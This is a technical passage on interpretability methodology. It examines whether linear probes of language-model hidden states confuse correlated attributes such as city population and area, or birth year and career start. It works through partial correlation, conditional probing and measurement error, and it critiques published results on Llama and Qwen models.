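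Weights and patterns can differ even more in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the two for 150 probes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. The pattern was nearly identical to the difference of class means, with a cosine of 0.99. It was also more stable than the weights when the training questions changed. The least similar pair of patterns for a probe had a median cosine of 0.99, compared with 0.82 and 0.84 for the weights.

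Using patterns instead of weights to locate population would gain that stability, but a pattern also picks up area when the two attributes are correlated. Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern of a single least-squares probe is proportional to each channel's covariance with the target, which in the two-attribute model is again (1, r). With exact coordinates, the probe's weights are (1, 0) and correctly leave area out, while its pattern still includes it.

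The pattern (1, r) correctly describes real cities, where the area coordinate rises by r on average for each unit of population. Haufe and colleagues similarly explain that the maps of correlated brain processes will highlight each other's channels because the processes are statistically dependent. The signal and the disturbance were independent in their simulation, so the good recovery there is little evidence about a case like population and area. Using the pattern as a set of weights gives the one-component PLS probe, which has a correlation of 0.81 with area.

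To separate the attributes in the pattern, a researcher has to include both in the regression. If each coordinate is predicted from true population and true area together, the coefficients are 1 and 0 for h₁ and 0 and 1 for h₂, whatever the noise. This works only if the researcher has measured every correlated attribute that matters. If the hidden state also holds fame and the regression leaves it out, population's coefficients will include part of fame's pattern. The estimates also get less precise as the attributes become more correlated. Their variance is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be for uncorrelated attributes, which is about 1.5 times for area and population but 25 times for birth year and start of career.

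### When the stored directions overlap

So far each attribute has had a coordinate to itself. In a real hidden state, "population" and "area" would be two directions among thousands of dimensions, with no guarantee of a right angle between them. Let u and v be directions of length 1, and let the hidden state be

h = pu + av

The overlap of the directions is their cosine, q = u · v. It depends on how the model arranges what it stores, not on r, the correlation between the attributes across cities. A model could store two uncorrelated attributes in nearly the same direction, or two strongly correlated ones at right angles.

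Reading the hidden state along u, the direction on which the model writes population, gives

u · h = p + qa

With an overlap of 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees, this reading correlates at 0.95 with population and 0.80 with area. To get population alone, the weights have to be at a right angle to v:

w = (u − qv)/(1 − q²)

This vector leans away from area and is 30 degrees from the population direction. If u lies along the first coordinate, w is (1, −0.58). The second coordinate contains only area, and its large weight makes area cancel out. A large weight on area can therefore mean either that the probe uses area as a stand-in for population or that it removes area from the reading. The two cases differ in how the output responds when area changes and population doesn't. Here the response is zero, so the probe is removing area.

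One-component PLS combines the effects of correlation and overlap. Its direction is u + rv, and its output responds to area (q + r)/(1 + qr) times as strongly as to population. This ratio is 0.83 at q = 0.5, compared with 0.57 when the two directions are at right angles. At q = 0.5, the output has a correlation of 0.91 with population and 0.86 with area. If the overlap equaled −r, the two effects would cancel and the output would respond only to population.

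Without noise, least squares separates the attributes perfectly unless their directions overlap completely. The weights w that do this have length 1/√(1 − q²), so if every dimension has noise of variance s, the reading has noise of variance s/(1 − q²). At an overlap of 0.9, that is more than five times s. The least-squares fit then responds partly to area, because weights that do so add less noise to the reading. With s = 0.1 in every dimension and the directions at right angles, the output responds to area only 0.07 times as strongly as to population. At an overlap of 0.9, with the same noise and the same cities, it responds to area 0.53 times as strongly, and R² falls from 0.91 to 0.83.

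As the overlap approaches 1, the hidden state approaches (p + a)u, where u is a magnitude direction shared by the two attributes. In that limit, a linear probe can only rescale the sum p + a, so no choice of penalty, number of components or training cities lets it recover population separately.

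## Controlling for area in the statistics

A researcher who has trained a population probe can check its output against area without changing the language model or retraining the probe. The probe's predictions, the true populations and the true areas form three lists with one entry per city. *Partial correlation* is the correlation between two of these lists after the linear effect of the third is removed from both.

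### Partial correlation

The calculation takes two regressions. One predicts the probe's output from area, and its errors are the part of the output that area doesn't account for. The other predicts population from area, and its errors are the part of population that area doesn't account for. The correlation between the two lists of errors is the partial correlation. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) follows this procedure, and for a rank-based version it replaces the values by their ranks before fitting the regressions. With a single control there is a shortcut, which Takagi and colleagues use with Spearman correlations:

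r(ŷ, p | a) = (r(ŷ, p) − r(ŷ, a)·r(p, a)) / √((1 − r(ŷ, a)²)(1 − r(p, a)²))

Here ŷ is the probe's output, p is population and a is area. Take the least-squares probe from the two-attribute model with a noisy population coordinate (s = 1) and an exact area coordinate. Its output correlates at 0.774 with population and 0.742 with area, and the two attributes correlate at 0.574. Controlling for area gives

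(0.774 − 0.742 × 0.574) / √((1 − 0.742²)(1 − 0.574²)) = 0.63

Swapping population and area gives the output's correlation with area after controlling for population:

(0.742 − 0.774 × 0.574) / √((1 − 0.774²)(1 − 0.574²)) = 0.57

The value of 0.63 corresponds to what Takagi and colleagues call *attribute fidelity*. If fidelity is high, the probe's output still rises with population among cities of similar area, so the output contains information about population that area doesn't provide. The value of 0.57 corresponds to *attribute contamination*. If contamination is high, the probe's output is larger for sprawling cities than for compact ones with the same population. A clean population probe should have high fidelity and near-zero contamination.

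Takagi and colleagues calculate contamination slightly differently. They apply the population probe to hidden states from questions about area, so their figure also depends on how the question affects those states. The difference disappears when the prompt is only the city's name.

Unlike shuffled labels, partial correlation detects the gazetteer model. Suppose the probe reads area with a noise variance of 1. Its output then has a correlation of 0.41 with population, but its fidelity is exactly zero. If the values are normally distributed, using ranks instead of logarithms would give the same probe a fidelity of about 0.01, because removing a linear effect from ranks isn't quite the same as removing it from the values.

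The form of the control can greatly affect the estimate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of language models. One of its estimates went from −0.026 with a linear control for capability to −0.110 with a quadratic control and −0.143 with ranks. Controlling for area in square kilometres is therefore likely to give a different answer from controlling for its logarithm.

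### The size of what remains

Partial correlation with area depends on what remains of a probe's output after removing population, but not on how much remains. For example, the one-component PLS probe on exact coordinates outputs p + 0.574a. Removing population leaves only the area term, so the output's partial correlation with area is 1.0. A lightly penalised ridge probe (L = 0.1) also has a partial correlation of 1.0 with area, although it gives area only 0.07 times the weight of population.

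*Semi-partial correlation* avoids this by removing population from area and leaving the output whole:

sr = (r(ŷ, a) − r(ŷ, p)·r(p, a)) / √(1 − r(p, a)²)

For the one-component probe, the semipartial correlation between the output and area, after removing population's linear effect from area, is (0.814 − 0.943 × 0.574)/0.819, or 0.33. Its square, 0.11, is how much R² rises when area is added to a regression that predicts the output from population. Researchers in other fields use the square in the same way. *Built structures influence patterns of energy demand and CO2 emissions across countries*, for instance, uses it to measure the variance that one predictor alone explains.

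| Probe | Weight on area relative to population | Partial correlation with area, given population | Semi-partial correlation | Share of output variance that only area explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, L = 0.1, exact coordinates | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| Ridge, L = 1, exact coordinates | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 5% |
| PLS, one component, exact coordinates | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Least squares, s = 1, t = 0 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 13% |

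The least-squares probe relies most on area but has the lowest partial correlation with it. The probe's output contains noise from the population coordinate, and controlling for population does not remove this noise, so area makes up a smaller share of what remains. Ranking these probes by partial correlation alone would therefore make the worst one appear cleanest, while the semi-partial correlation ranks them correctly.

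A probe can have both high fidelity and high contamination. The one-component probe has a partial correlation of 1.0 with population given area, and also of 1.0 with area given population. Population alone explains 34% of the variance in its output, area alone explains 11%, and variation shared by the two attributes explains the remaining 55%. No calculation using only the probe's outputs, the populations and the areas can assign the shared part to one attribute.

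Papers name these quantities inconsistently. *partR2*, which describes a statistics package, reserves "partial R²" for the variance explained after removing the other predictors' share, and notes that it is larger than the semi-partial version. Other papers use "partial R²" for the increase in R², which is the semi-partial version.

### Conditional probing

Partial and semi-partial correlations judge a probe that somebody has already fitted. One can also ask whether the hidden state helps to predict population for a person who already knows the area. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed training one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state together, then subtracting:

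gain = Perf(baseline and hidden state) − Perf(baseline)

For cities, the baseline would be area, and R² can measure performance. In the gazetteer model, area alone gives an R² of 0.33, and adding the hidden state leaves it at 0.33.

The more common practice is to score the hidden state by itself and subtract the baseline's score. This is misleading when the two contain different information. Suppose a hidden state holds a very noisy population coordinate (s = 4) and nothing about area. A probe on it has an R² of 0.20, which is 0.13 below area alone, so the subtraction gives a negative score. But a probe on the hidden state and area together reaches 0.43, which is 0.10 above area alone. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point with parts of speech. A hidden state that encoded part of speech only where the word's identity leaves it ambiguous would score below the word's identity, even though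 it held the information a researcher wants to find. They also observe that the control functions of Pimentel and colleagues, as used in practice, amount to this subtraction.

In their experiments, the baseline was the input layer, which represents each word without its context. For coarse parts of speech in ELMo, plain subtraction measured 0.20 bits of information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditional probing measured 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent difference between the layers therefore came from the second layer losing information that the word alone provided. In RoBERTa, a later BERT-type model, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in later layers under plain subtraction, but conditional probing showed that the part not available from the word persists into much deeper layers.

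The same correction helps with choosing a layer for a population probe. In the earlier example, R² was higher for the layer with the noisier population signal, at 0.60 against 0.56. Given area, the gain is larger for the layer with the cleaner signal, at 0.31 against 0.27.

Hewitt and colleagues define the gain in terms of *V-information*, which measures what a limited family of probes can extract. For a family V, the remaining uncertainty about Y given R is the smallest average loss that any probe f in the family can reach:

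H_V(Y | R) = inf E[−log f[R](Y)]

The conditional information is H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R), where B is the baseline. If the family V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary conditional mutual information. The paper's experiments used linear classifiers.

In ridge regression, if area is added as one more column beside five thousand hidden-state numbers, the penalty shrinks its weight too, and some of area's predictive power can be wrongly attributed to the hidden state. Leaving the weight on area unpenalised in both probes prevents this.

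A large gain shows that the hidden state contains information about population that area doesn't provide, but that information could still be fame or country. The gain also doesn't show how a particular probe uses the hidden state. With exact coordinates, the gain is 0.67, the highest possible, yet the output of the one-component PLS probe on those coordinates still has a correlation of 0.81 with area. This correlation matters if the researcher later uses the probe's direction for something else.

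### Errors in the area figures

All of these methods assume that the area figures are right. A recorded area can be out of date, or it can describe a metropolitan region while the population figure describes the municipality inside it. Suppose a probe reads area perfectly and nothing else, and the researcher controls for recorded areas with an error variance of 0.25. The output then correlates at 0.894 with recorded area, and population correlates with recorded area at 0.513. The fidelity should be zero, but the formula gives

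(0.574 − 0.894 × 0.513) / √((1 − 0.894²)(1 − 0.513²)) = 0.30

In a sample of 777 places, as many as Takagi and colleagues used, this would be more than eight standard errors from zero. It happens because the probe recovers area more accurately than the recorded figure does. The part of area that the recorded figure misses remains in the probe's output after the control, and it correlates with population because area does. Conditional probing has the same weakness. Recorded area alone explains 26% of the variation in population, and adding a hidden state that contains only area raises that to 33%, a gain of 0.07.

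More accurate data lowers the false fidelity only slowly. Reducing the error variance from 0.25 to 0.05 lowers the false fidelity from 0.30 to 0.15, and it is still 0.07 when the error variance is 0.01.

An error variance of 0.25 means that true area accounts for 80% of the variance in the recorded figures. This is a reliability of 0.8, which Westfall and Yarkoni describe as conventionally acceptable in psychology. Even at this level, a test for an independent effect in a study with 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2 would give a false positive 25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. In another of their examples, with reliabilities of 0.4 and strong confounding, a true partial correlation of 0.01 is estimated at 0.22 on average in samples of 100.

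As a remedy, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, which includes the measurement error in the model. It works best with several measurements of each quantity, since their agreement shows how reliable they are. With only one area figure per city, the researcher has to assume a reliability, and Westfall and Yarkoni advise repeating the analysis over a range of assumptions. In their reanalysis of personality data, two related measures of neuroticism both predicted drug use as long as their assumed reliabilities were at least 0.5. For cities, the analysis might show that the probe reads population unless the area figures are less than 70% reliable, a claim specific enough for readers to dispute.

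Braun (2026) encountered a related problem in *Excess Separability*, which tests whether language models' hidden states distinguish benchmark questions deliberately included in their training data from questions they didn't see. The two sets of questions also differ in wording, so Braun subtracts an estimate of the separation that wording alone would produce. Across different random splits of the data, this estimate's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution he was testing against. Including this variation raised the p-value of his one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. His simulations had missed the problem because they controlled for the exact variable that made the questions differ, while the control used on real text is only a proxy for it. The problem also appeared in simulation when he made the control worse.

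### Attributes that hardly differ

Controlling for start of career leaves only 4% of the variance in birth year, while controlling for area leaves 67% of the variance in population, so equally good probes can have very different fidelities. Suppose a probe reads only its own attribute, with a noise variance of 0.1. Its R² is 0.91 after rescaling. If the attribute is population and the control is area, the fidelity is 0.93. If the attribute is birth year and the control is start of career, the fidelity is 0.53, because the noise variance is more than twice the variance that remains in birth year. A fidelity of 0.53 for a date is therefore not evidence that the probe mixes the two dates, and it is not directly comparable with a fidelity for a city attribute.

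Errors in the control also distort the result far more. A probe that reads only the year a career started has a false fidelity of 0.44 for birth year when the recorded start years used as the control have an error variance of 0.01. If the dates have a standard deviation of 50 years, that is an error of about five years, which seems plausible for a date this vague. At an error variance of 0.25, the false fidelity reaches 0.91.

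Westfall and Yarkoni examined a similar inference in psychology, where researchers conclude that two measures capture different things because each predicts an outcome when controlling for the other. If both measure the same thing with a reliability of 0.8, and that thing has a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, researchers studying 300 people will wrongly reach this conclusion more than 65% of the time. So finding that two date probes each keep some fidelity is weak evidence that the model stores two dates.

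### True area or the model's area

A language model may be wrong about a city's area, and its hidden states can only reflect the area it has learned. Whether to control for the true area or the learned area depends largely on the target. If the target is the true population, controlling for true area works as long as the model's errors about area are unrelated to population. Those errors then only add noise to the area coordinate, and a probe that reads only area still has a fidelity of zero.

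Heinzerling and Inui trained their probes on the model's own answers, and for such probes true area can be the wrong control. Suppose the model estimates the populations of obscure places partly from their areas. If it overestimates a town's area, its population estimate will also be higher. Suppose also that its errors about area have a variance of 0.25, and that each error shifts its population estimate by 0.574 times as much. A probe that reads only the model's area estimate will then have a partial correlation of 0.33 with the model's population estimate after controlling for true area. This is the previous problem again, because true area is an inaccurate measure of the model's area estimate. Controlling for the model's area estimate instead leaves no variation in the probe's output to correlate with the population estimate.

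The statistics can't show whether the model infers population from area. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that reversing an arrow in the causal diagram, which turns a confounder into a step in the causal chain, leaves all the correlations unchanged, and that the test for a remaining association is the same in both cases. A model that infers population from area could therefore produce the same numbers as a probe that confuses the two.

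Believed area is also hard to measure, because a model's answers about area may be a poor guide to its hidden states. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) compared Llama 3 8B's answers about 3,142 US counties with the predictions of a ridge probe on its hidden states, tested on US states the probe hadn't seen in training. For population, the model's answers were exactly right for many counties, especially large ones. For the other statistics plotted, the answers bunched on a few values, while the probe's predictions were spread out. The probe was much more accurate than the answers on uncommon statistics, such as the share of mortgages in arrears. The paper doesn't list area among its key variables, but if the model answers questions about area with a few round numbers, controlling for those answers would leave much of the area information in place.

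Training a second probe for area and controlling for its output doesn't solve this problem, because that probe has the same fault as the first. With exact coordinates, the outputs of the one-component probes for population and area correlate at 0.96, though the attributes themselves correlate at 0.57. Controlling for the area probe's output would remove 92% of the variance in the population probe's output, including most of its information about population.

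The sensible default is probably to pair true area with true population, and the model's area with the model's population. If the two pairings give different results, the difference is informative because only the model's mistakes can produce it.

### Several correlated attributes at once

Area is one of several attributes that vary with population. Takagi and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a single confounder and doesn't scale to several, and they suggest multivariate causal inference or factor analysis for future work. The arithmetic extends easily, since the two regressions can include any number of controls. One can also apply the formula repeatedly, adding one control each time, as *Global target mRNA specification and regulation by the RNA-binding protein ZFP36* does in a study of gene regulation. Based on the correlations in Wikidata, for example, controlling for area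 leaves 67% of the variance in population, and adding latitude would reduce that only to about 65%.

The data are the harder part, because every city in the sample needs an accurate figure for every control. Pairwise correlations from different samples can't replace these figures, because they can be inconsistent with one another, as the Wikidata correlations for dates are.

One can also predict the hidden states from all the attributes together, rather than the attributes from the hidden states. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Decodability* for BERT and for wav2vec2, a speech model. They fitted a ridge regression from several groups of features to the hidden states, then dropped one group at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. A few of the features were numerical, such as a word's position and its depth in the sentence's grammatical structure.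 Grammar and vocabulary are strongly correlated, but each contributed something that the other couldn't replace. They stress that the method is observational, so it can't show what the model does with either.

If a hidden state stores population and area exactly and equally strongly, dropping either one loses 34% of the variance, and the remaining 33% can't be assigned to either. For birth year and start of career, dropping either one loses only 2%, so the method still treats the attributes evenly but leaves nearly all of the variance unassigned.

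*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) handles the shared part differently. ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) was designed to audit neural networks in medicine, where a disease classifier may rely on the patient's sex or the scanner's settings. It starts with a form of PLS that has several variables on both sides. This step finds the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of hidden-state dimensions that covary most, subtracts each from its own side, and repeats until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. The concepts include the outcome the network predicts.

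ICON then divides up each pair's variance by regressing the hidden-state side on the concepts one at a time, starting with the concept that has the largest weight. Each concept gets only the variance that the earlier ones don't explain, so any shared variance goes to the strongest concept. Adding up the pairs gives the percentage of the layer's variance attributed to each concept and the percentage left unexplained.

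Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on 90 networks trained on artificial images, where they could calculate each concept's true importance by intervening on the process that generated the images. ICON's error, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (complete disagreement), was 0.34 and 0.22 at two internal layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance of the irrelevant ones as measured by linear probes grew 8 to 12 times, while ICON's estimate barely changed. At the network's final output, a single number, the plain drop in R² was slightly more accurate than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. A probe's output is also a single number, so an ordinary regression on all the measured attributes may be enough to judge a probe, and ICON would be more useful for judging a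 whole layer.

They next inserted a picture of a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions. The network had never seen this artifact in training, so its importance in the last layers should be zero. As the correlation between the artifact and melanoma in the test images rose from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON's estimate of its importance stayed below 1%, while the linear probe's estimate rose to as much as 12%. In a network that detected binge drinking from brain scans, ICON identified the patient's sex as important. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3% (chance is 50%) after they retrained the network on data balanced by sex, which supports ICON's result.

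Some of the concepts were numerical, such as age, systolic blood pressure and reaction time in the tests on a network that estimated age from brain scans. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in that network's output to age and left about 22% unexplained. But all the tests used images or brain scans, and none used a language model or pairs of attributes like population and area. In the tests with artificial images, the concepts that influenced the images were also independent of one another. ICON therefore had to reject correlated concepts that the network didn't store, but it was never tested on the hardest case for cities, where it would have to divide the variance between two correlated concepts that the network did store.

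The two-attribute model suggests that ICON would divide the layer unevenly between correlated attributes. Suppose the hidden state stores population and area equally strongly, but the area coordinate is very slightly noisier. Population then has the larger weight in the first pair, so ICON assigns it the variance the two attributes share, attributing 79% of the layer to population and 21% to area. If the population coordinate were slightly noisier instead, the percentages would swap. For birth year and start of career, ICON would assign 98% to one date and 1% to the other.

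## The measurements on population and area in Llama and Qwen

Takagi and colleagues provide the main direct evidence on whether probes confuse population with area. They tested two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 32 billion. The attributes were area, population, elevation, latitude and longitude for places, and birth year, death year and start of career for people.

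### Probes, prompts and test sets

For each attribute, the researchers fitted PLS probes to the 1,000 training examples that Heinzerling and Inui had assembled. They varied the layer and the number of components, ranked the combinations by R² for the probe's own attribute, and averaged each result over the best five. For results at a single layer, they averaged over the three best numbers of components. Averaging makes the results less dependent on one lucky setting. But it doesn't favour probes that separate the two attributes, because putting weight on area can raise a population probe's R².

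The researchers did not use the 777 test places and 402 test people for fitting or tuning. With samples of this size, the standard error of a partial correlation is about 0.04 for places and 0.05 for people. The samples are also unusual because they include only places and people with a value for every attribute. For example, all 402 people are dead and have a recorded start of career, so they are probably better known than most people in Wikidata.

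The probe takes as input the hidden state at the last token, which is the question mark in a full question such as "What is the area of Texas?" To test whether a population probe also predicts area, the researchers apply it to hidden states from questions about *area* and compare its output with the true area. In the control condition, the prompt contains only the name, "Texas".

### Average correlations in four models

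In the table, "own attribute" is the average Spearman correlation between a probe's output and the attribute it was trained on. "Other attributes" is the average absolute correlation when a probe trained on one attribute is used to predict a different attribute.

| Model | Full question, own attribute | Full question, other attributes | Bare name, own attribute | Bare name, other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
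| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.818 | 0.251 | 0.736 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.807 | 0.291 | 0.736 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.731 | 0.196 | 0.674 | 0.178 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.766 | 0.207 | 0.728 | 0.190 |

A full question improves the probes in every model, on average by 0.04 to 0.08 on their own attributes. Average correlations with other attributes also rise, by 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the models and by nearly 0.10 in Llama 3.1 70B. The standard deviation across pairs of attributes is about 0.2, almost as large as the average correlation, because a person's dates predict one another well while most attributes of places don't.

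The results don't show whether confounding increases or decreases with model size. In a supplementary analysis, Takagi and colleagues chose the layers and numbers of components that gave the highest correlations for each pair, rather than those that gave the best R² for the probe's own attribute. With these settings, correlations between attributes grew with model size in Llama, while in Qwen the larger model's probes were more specific to their own attributes. Choosing settings for high correlations inflates them, so these values are closer to upper limits than to estimates.

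### The asymmetry between population and area

The layer-by-layer results give attribute fidelity and attribute contamination separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, the population probe has fidelity above 0.7 and contamination below 0.3, while the area probe has fidelity below 0.6 and contamination above 0.4. So the area probe tracks population more than the population probe tracks area, although the two probes predict each other's attribute about equally well before any control.

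The results for the dates are similar. The birth-year probe's fidelity peaks above 0.3, with contamination below 0.2, while the career probe's fidelity is below 0.2 and its contamination is above 0.4. The researchers report broadly the same asymmetries in the other models, with less contamination between the dates in Qwen2.5-32B.

Their explanation is that better-known attributes dominate. Texts mention a city's population more often than its area, and a person's birth year more often than the year they started work. Language models tend to recall popular facts better, so what a model stores about a minor attribute could be mixed with what it stores about a related major one. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. A test would need counts of how often each attribute appears in training text, or at least a measure of how accurately each model recalls each attribute.

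### A signal for the size of the answer

A shared magnitude direction could encode the size of whichever attribute the question is about. At the question mark, where the model may already be computing its answer, this direction could encode how large that answer will be. A population probe that picks up this direction would have high contamination on area questions even if area had no effect on its output on population questions.

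These cases are hard to tell apart in the two-attribute model. If a probe reads only the size of the answer, with a noise variance of 1, its fidelity and contamination are both 0.63. A least-squares probe that mixes the attributes, because the coordinate for its own attribute is noisy and the other is exact, has almost the same values, 0.63 and 0.57. The first probe would be safe to use on population questions, but the second would overestimate the population of sprawling places.

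Measuring the population probe's contamination on population questions would tell them apart. Takagi and colleagues don't report this, although they could calculate it from the hidden states they collected.

Their figures can still help when sorted by question. The population probe's contamination and the area probe's fidelity both come from area questions, and they differ only in which probe is tested. Both measure how well that probe predicts area once population is controlled for. The table groups the values for Llama 3.1 8B by question.

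| Question about | Attribute predicted | Attribute controlled for | Probe trained on the predicted attribute | Probe trained on the other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Population | Area | above 0.7 | above 0.4 |
| Area | Area | Population | below 0.6 | below 0.3 |
| Birth year | Birth year | Start of career | above 0.3 | above 0.4 |
| Start of career | Start of career | Birth year | below 0.2 | below 0.2 |

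For the dates, the choice of question seems to matter more than the choice of probe. Both probes recover something that start of career doesn't explain when the question is about birth year, but little that birth year doesn't explain when the question is about start of career. A single direction for "the year in the answer" would produce this pattern if the hidden states encoded birth years more accurately than career dates. The asymmetry would then come from the questions, and the career probe would be no more contaminated than the birth-year probe.

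That explanation fits places less well. If both probes read the same signal, the two values in each row would be equal. The bounds are too loose to rule this out, but it would be odd to describe a value below 0.3 as "below 0.6". So the population and area probes probably read at least partly different things, though both may also partly read the answer's size.

### Evidence from bare names

When the prompt is only "Texas", it contains no question, so the probe can't be picking up a signal about the size of the answer. Any correlation between a population probe's output and area that remains after controlling for population must therefore come from information about Texas itself.

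The averages fall only modestly in this condition, so answer size can't explain most of the correlation between attributes. Some of the fall reflects lower accuracy overall, since probes also do worse on their own attributes. Dividing the average for other attributes by the average for a probe's own attribute roughly adjusts for this. In the Qwen models, the ratio is 0.27 with a full question and 0.26 with a bare name. It falls from 0.31 to 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.36 to 0.27 in Llama 3.1 70B. A signal that depends on the question could therefore be substantial in Llama 3.1 70B, but there is little sign of one in the Qwen models.

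These averages cover many pairs, however, and Takagi and colleagues don't report the bare-name fidelity and contamination for the population-area pair separately. Even those numbers would not show whether the model mixes the two attributes or the probe mixes them even though the model stores them separately. A bare name also doesn't require the model to retrieve a population, so if the population reading is worse in this condition, the model may not have retrieved the fact yet.

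### Unequal accuracy as an explanation

The asymmetry can arise even when a model stores population and area in separate coordinates, if it stores population more accurately. A least-squares probe for area would then rely on population more than a probe for population relies on area.

Suppose the population coordinate has a noise variance of 0.4 and the area coordinate 1.5, with the usual correlation of 0.574 between the attributes. For the dates, suppose the noise variances are 0.1 for birth year and 0.4 for start of career, with a correlation of 0.98. Least-squares probes would then have these values:

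| Probe | Fidelity, Llama 3.1 8B | Fidelity, worked example | Contamination, Llama 3.1 8B | Contamination, worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | above 0.7 | 0.79 | below 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Area | below 0.6 | 0.53 | above 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Birth year | above 0.3 | 0.50 | below 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Start of career | below 0.2 | 0.18 | above 0.4 | 0.46 |

All eight values satisfy the reported bounds, so the asymmetry alone can't support the conclusion that the attributes occupy an overlapping subspace. This match isn't evidence that Llama works this way, because the noise levels are free choices and the bounds are loose. The example matches Takagi and colleagues' account in that the better-known attribute dominates, but differs from it in that the mixing happens entirely in the probe.

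Repeating the analysis on places for which the model's population and area answers are equally accurate could help compare the explanations. If the asymmetry arises because the model has learned one attribute better than the other, it should shrink for these places.

### Whether the models amplify real correlations

According to the abstract, language models "encode real-world numerical correlations but tend to systematically amplify them". The evidence is that some correlations between a probe's output for one attribute and another attribute match or exceed the natural correlation between the two.

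A reasonable argument for this is that a probe that read only population, and did so imperfectly, should correlate less strongly with area than population itself does. If its correlation with population were 0.8, and its errors were unrelated to area, its correlation with area should be about 0.8 × 0.574, or 0.46. Even a correlation with area of 0.574, the same as population's own, would need an explanation.

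The probe could easily be the cause, though. In the worked example above, the area probe's output correlates at 0.66 with population, higher than the 0.574 in the data, even though the two attributes have separate coordinates and the model doesn't amplify their correlation. One-component PLS, as described earlier, reaches 0.81 with exact coordinates. Takagi and colleagues don't compare their results with those from the same PLS procedure on artificial hidden states that keep the attributes separate. Without that comparison, a correlation above 0.574 can't be attributed to amplification by the model.

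Full questions make the cross-test harder to compare with the natural correlation, which is between two attributes of the same place. The cross-test correlates a place's true area with the population probe's output on a question about area. If that output reflects a signal for the size of the answer, the correlation could be high even for unrelated attributes. Calling it an amplified correlation would then be misleading, because it would not result from how population and area vary together. Bare names avoid this problem, so they test the claim better.

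The averages don't show a systematic effect either. Across the 13 pairs of attributes that belong to the same kind of entity, the natural correlations in the larger Wikidata samples average 0.35 in absolute value. The corresponding averages for the probes are lower, between 0.18 and 0.29, but the comparison is probably unfair because they appear to include mixed pairs, such as a birth-year probe applied to questions about area. If those 15 mixed pairs count as zero, the natural average falls to 0.16, and the probes seem to amplify the correlations rather than weaken them. Because the answer depends on which pairs go into the average, the claim rests on individual pairs.

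The most striking pair is a person's birth year and start of career. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe trained on start of career predicts birth year slightly better than the probe trained on birth year does. Takagi and colleagues infer that the model doesn't clearly separate the two. That may be true, but we should expect the two probes to perform almost equally when their labels correlate at 0.98. If the gap between birth and first job is unrelated to anything in the hidden state, career dates are birth years plus a constant and some noise. The constant doesn't affect Spearman correlation, and the noise averages out with enough people, so probes trained on either set of labels would rank people the same way.

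The two probes also correlate almost equally well with birth year in the worked example, where the model stores the dates separately. The correlation is 0.961 for the birth-year probe and 0.960 for the career probe. A small difference between the training samples could put the career probe ahead, and the samples differ because each attribute has its own 1,000 entities. People with a recorded career start may be more famous on average, which would give the career probe cleaner examples to learn from.

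The finding that probes exaggerate correlations between attributes seems sound for some pairs, and it matters to anyone who uses such probes. But these measurements don't establish the stronger claim that the models themselves exaggerate the correlations.

### Examples that shift the answer

Takagi and colleagues also tested whether numbers elsewhere in a prompt affect the model's answer. They put question-and-answer pairs about other entities before each question, a technique called few-shot prompting. A question about the area of Sapporo might follow examples giving the areas of Anaheim and Yazd. They asked 1,000 questions for each of six attributes and calculated the partial correlation between the model's answer and the average of the example answers, controlling for the true value.

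In all four models, the correlation rose with the number of examples, and it was higher in the smaller models. Changing the layout of the examples or sorting their answers made no systematic difference. Using examples with a wider range of answers lowered the correlation slightly.

The probe readings also shifted. The researchers applied their PLS probes to the hidden state at the question's final question mark, using prompts with eight examples. After controlling for the true value, the probe's output correlated with the average of the examples. In Llama, this correlation peaked around the middle layers and then declined, while in Qwen it dipped early, rose slowly and peaked again late. The probe's output correlated less strongly with the model's answer than with the examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. Takagi and colleagues suggest that larger models retrieve the memorised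 fact in nonlinear or high-dimensional ways that a linear probe doesn't capture, but they don't test this.

A gap between a model's stored information and its answers also occurs in other settings. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models to compare entities on numerical attributes, such as the lengths of two rivers. The answers often contradicted numbers the models had learned.

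The few-shot experiment shows that a PLS direction for an attribute also responds to numbers in the prompt. Capturing this shift took fewer components than capturing the attribute itself, which fits a simple "large or small" signal. But the examples in the published prompt concern the same attribute as the question, so the shift doesn't show that area and population share a direction. The examples may also be relevant to the question. If a model's estimate of Sapporo's area is uncertain, a series of answers near 130 could reasonably serve as evidence about the answer's scale or unit. Because the measure is a correlation, it doesn't show how far the answers moved.

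### The search for a shared magnitude direction

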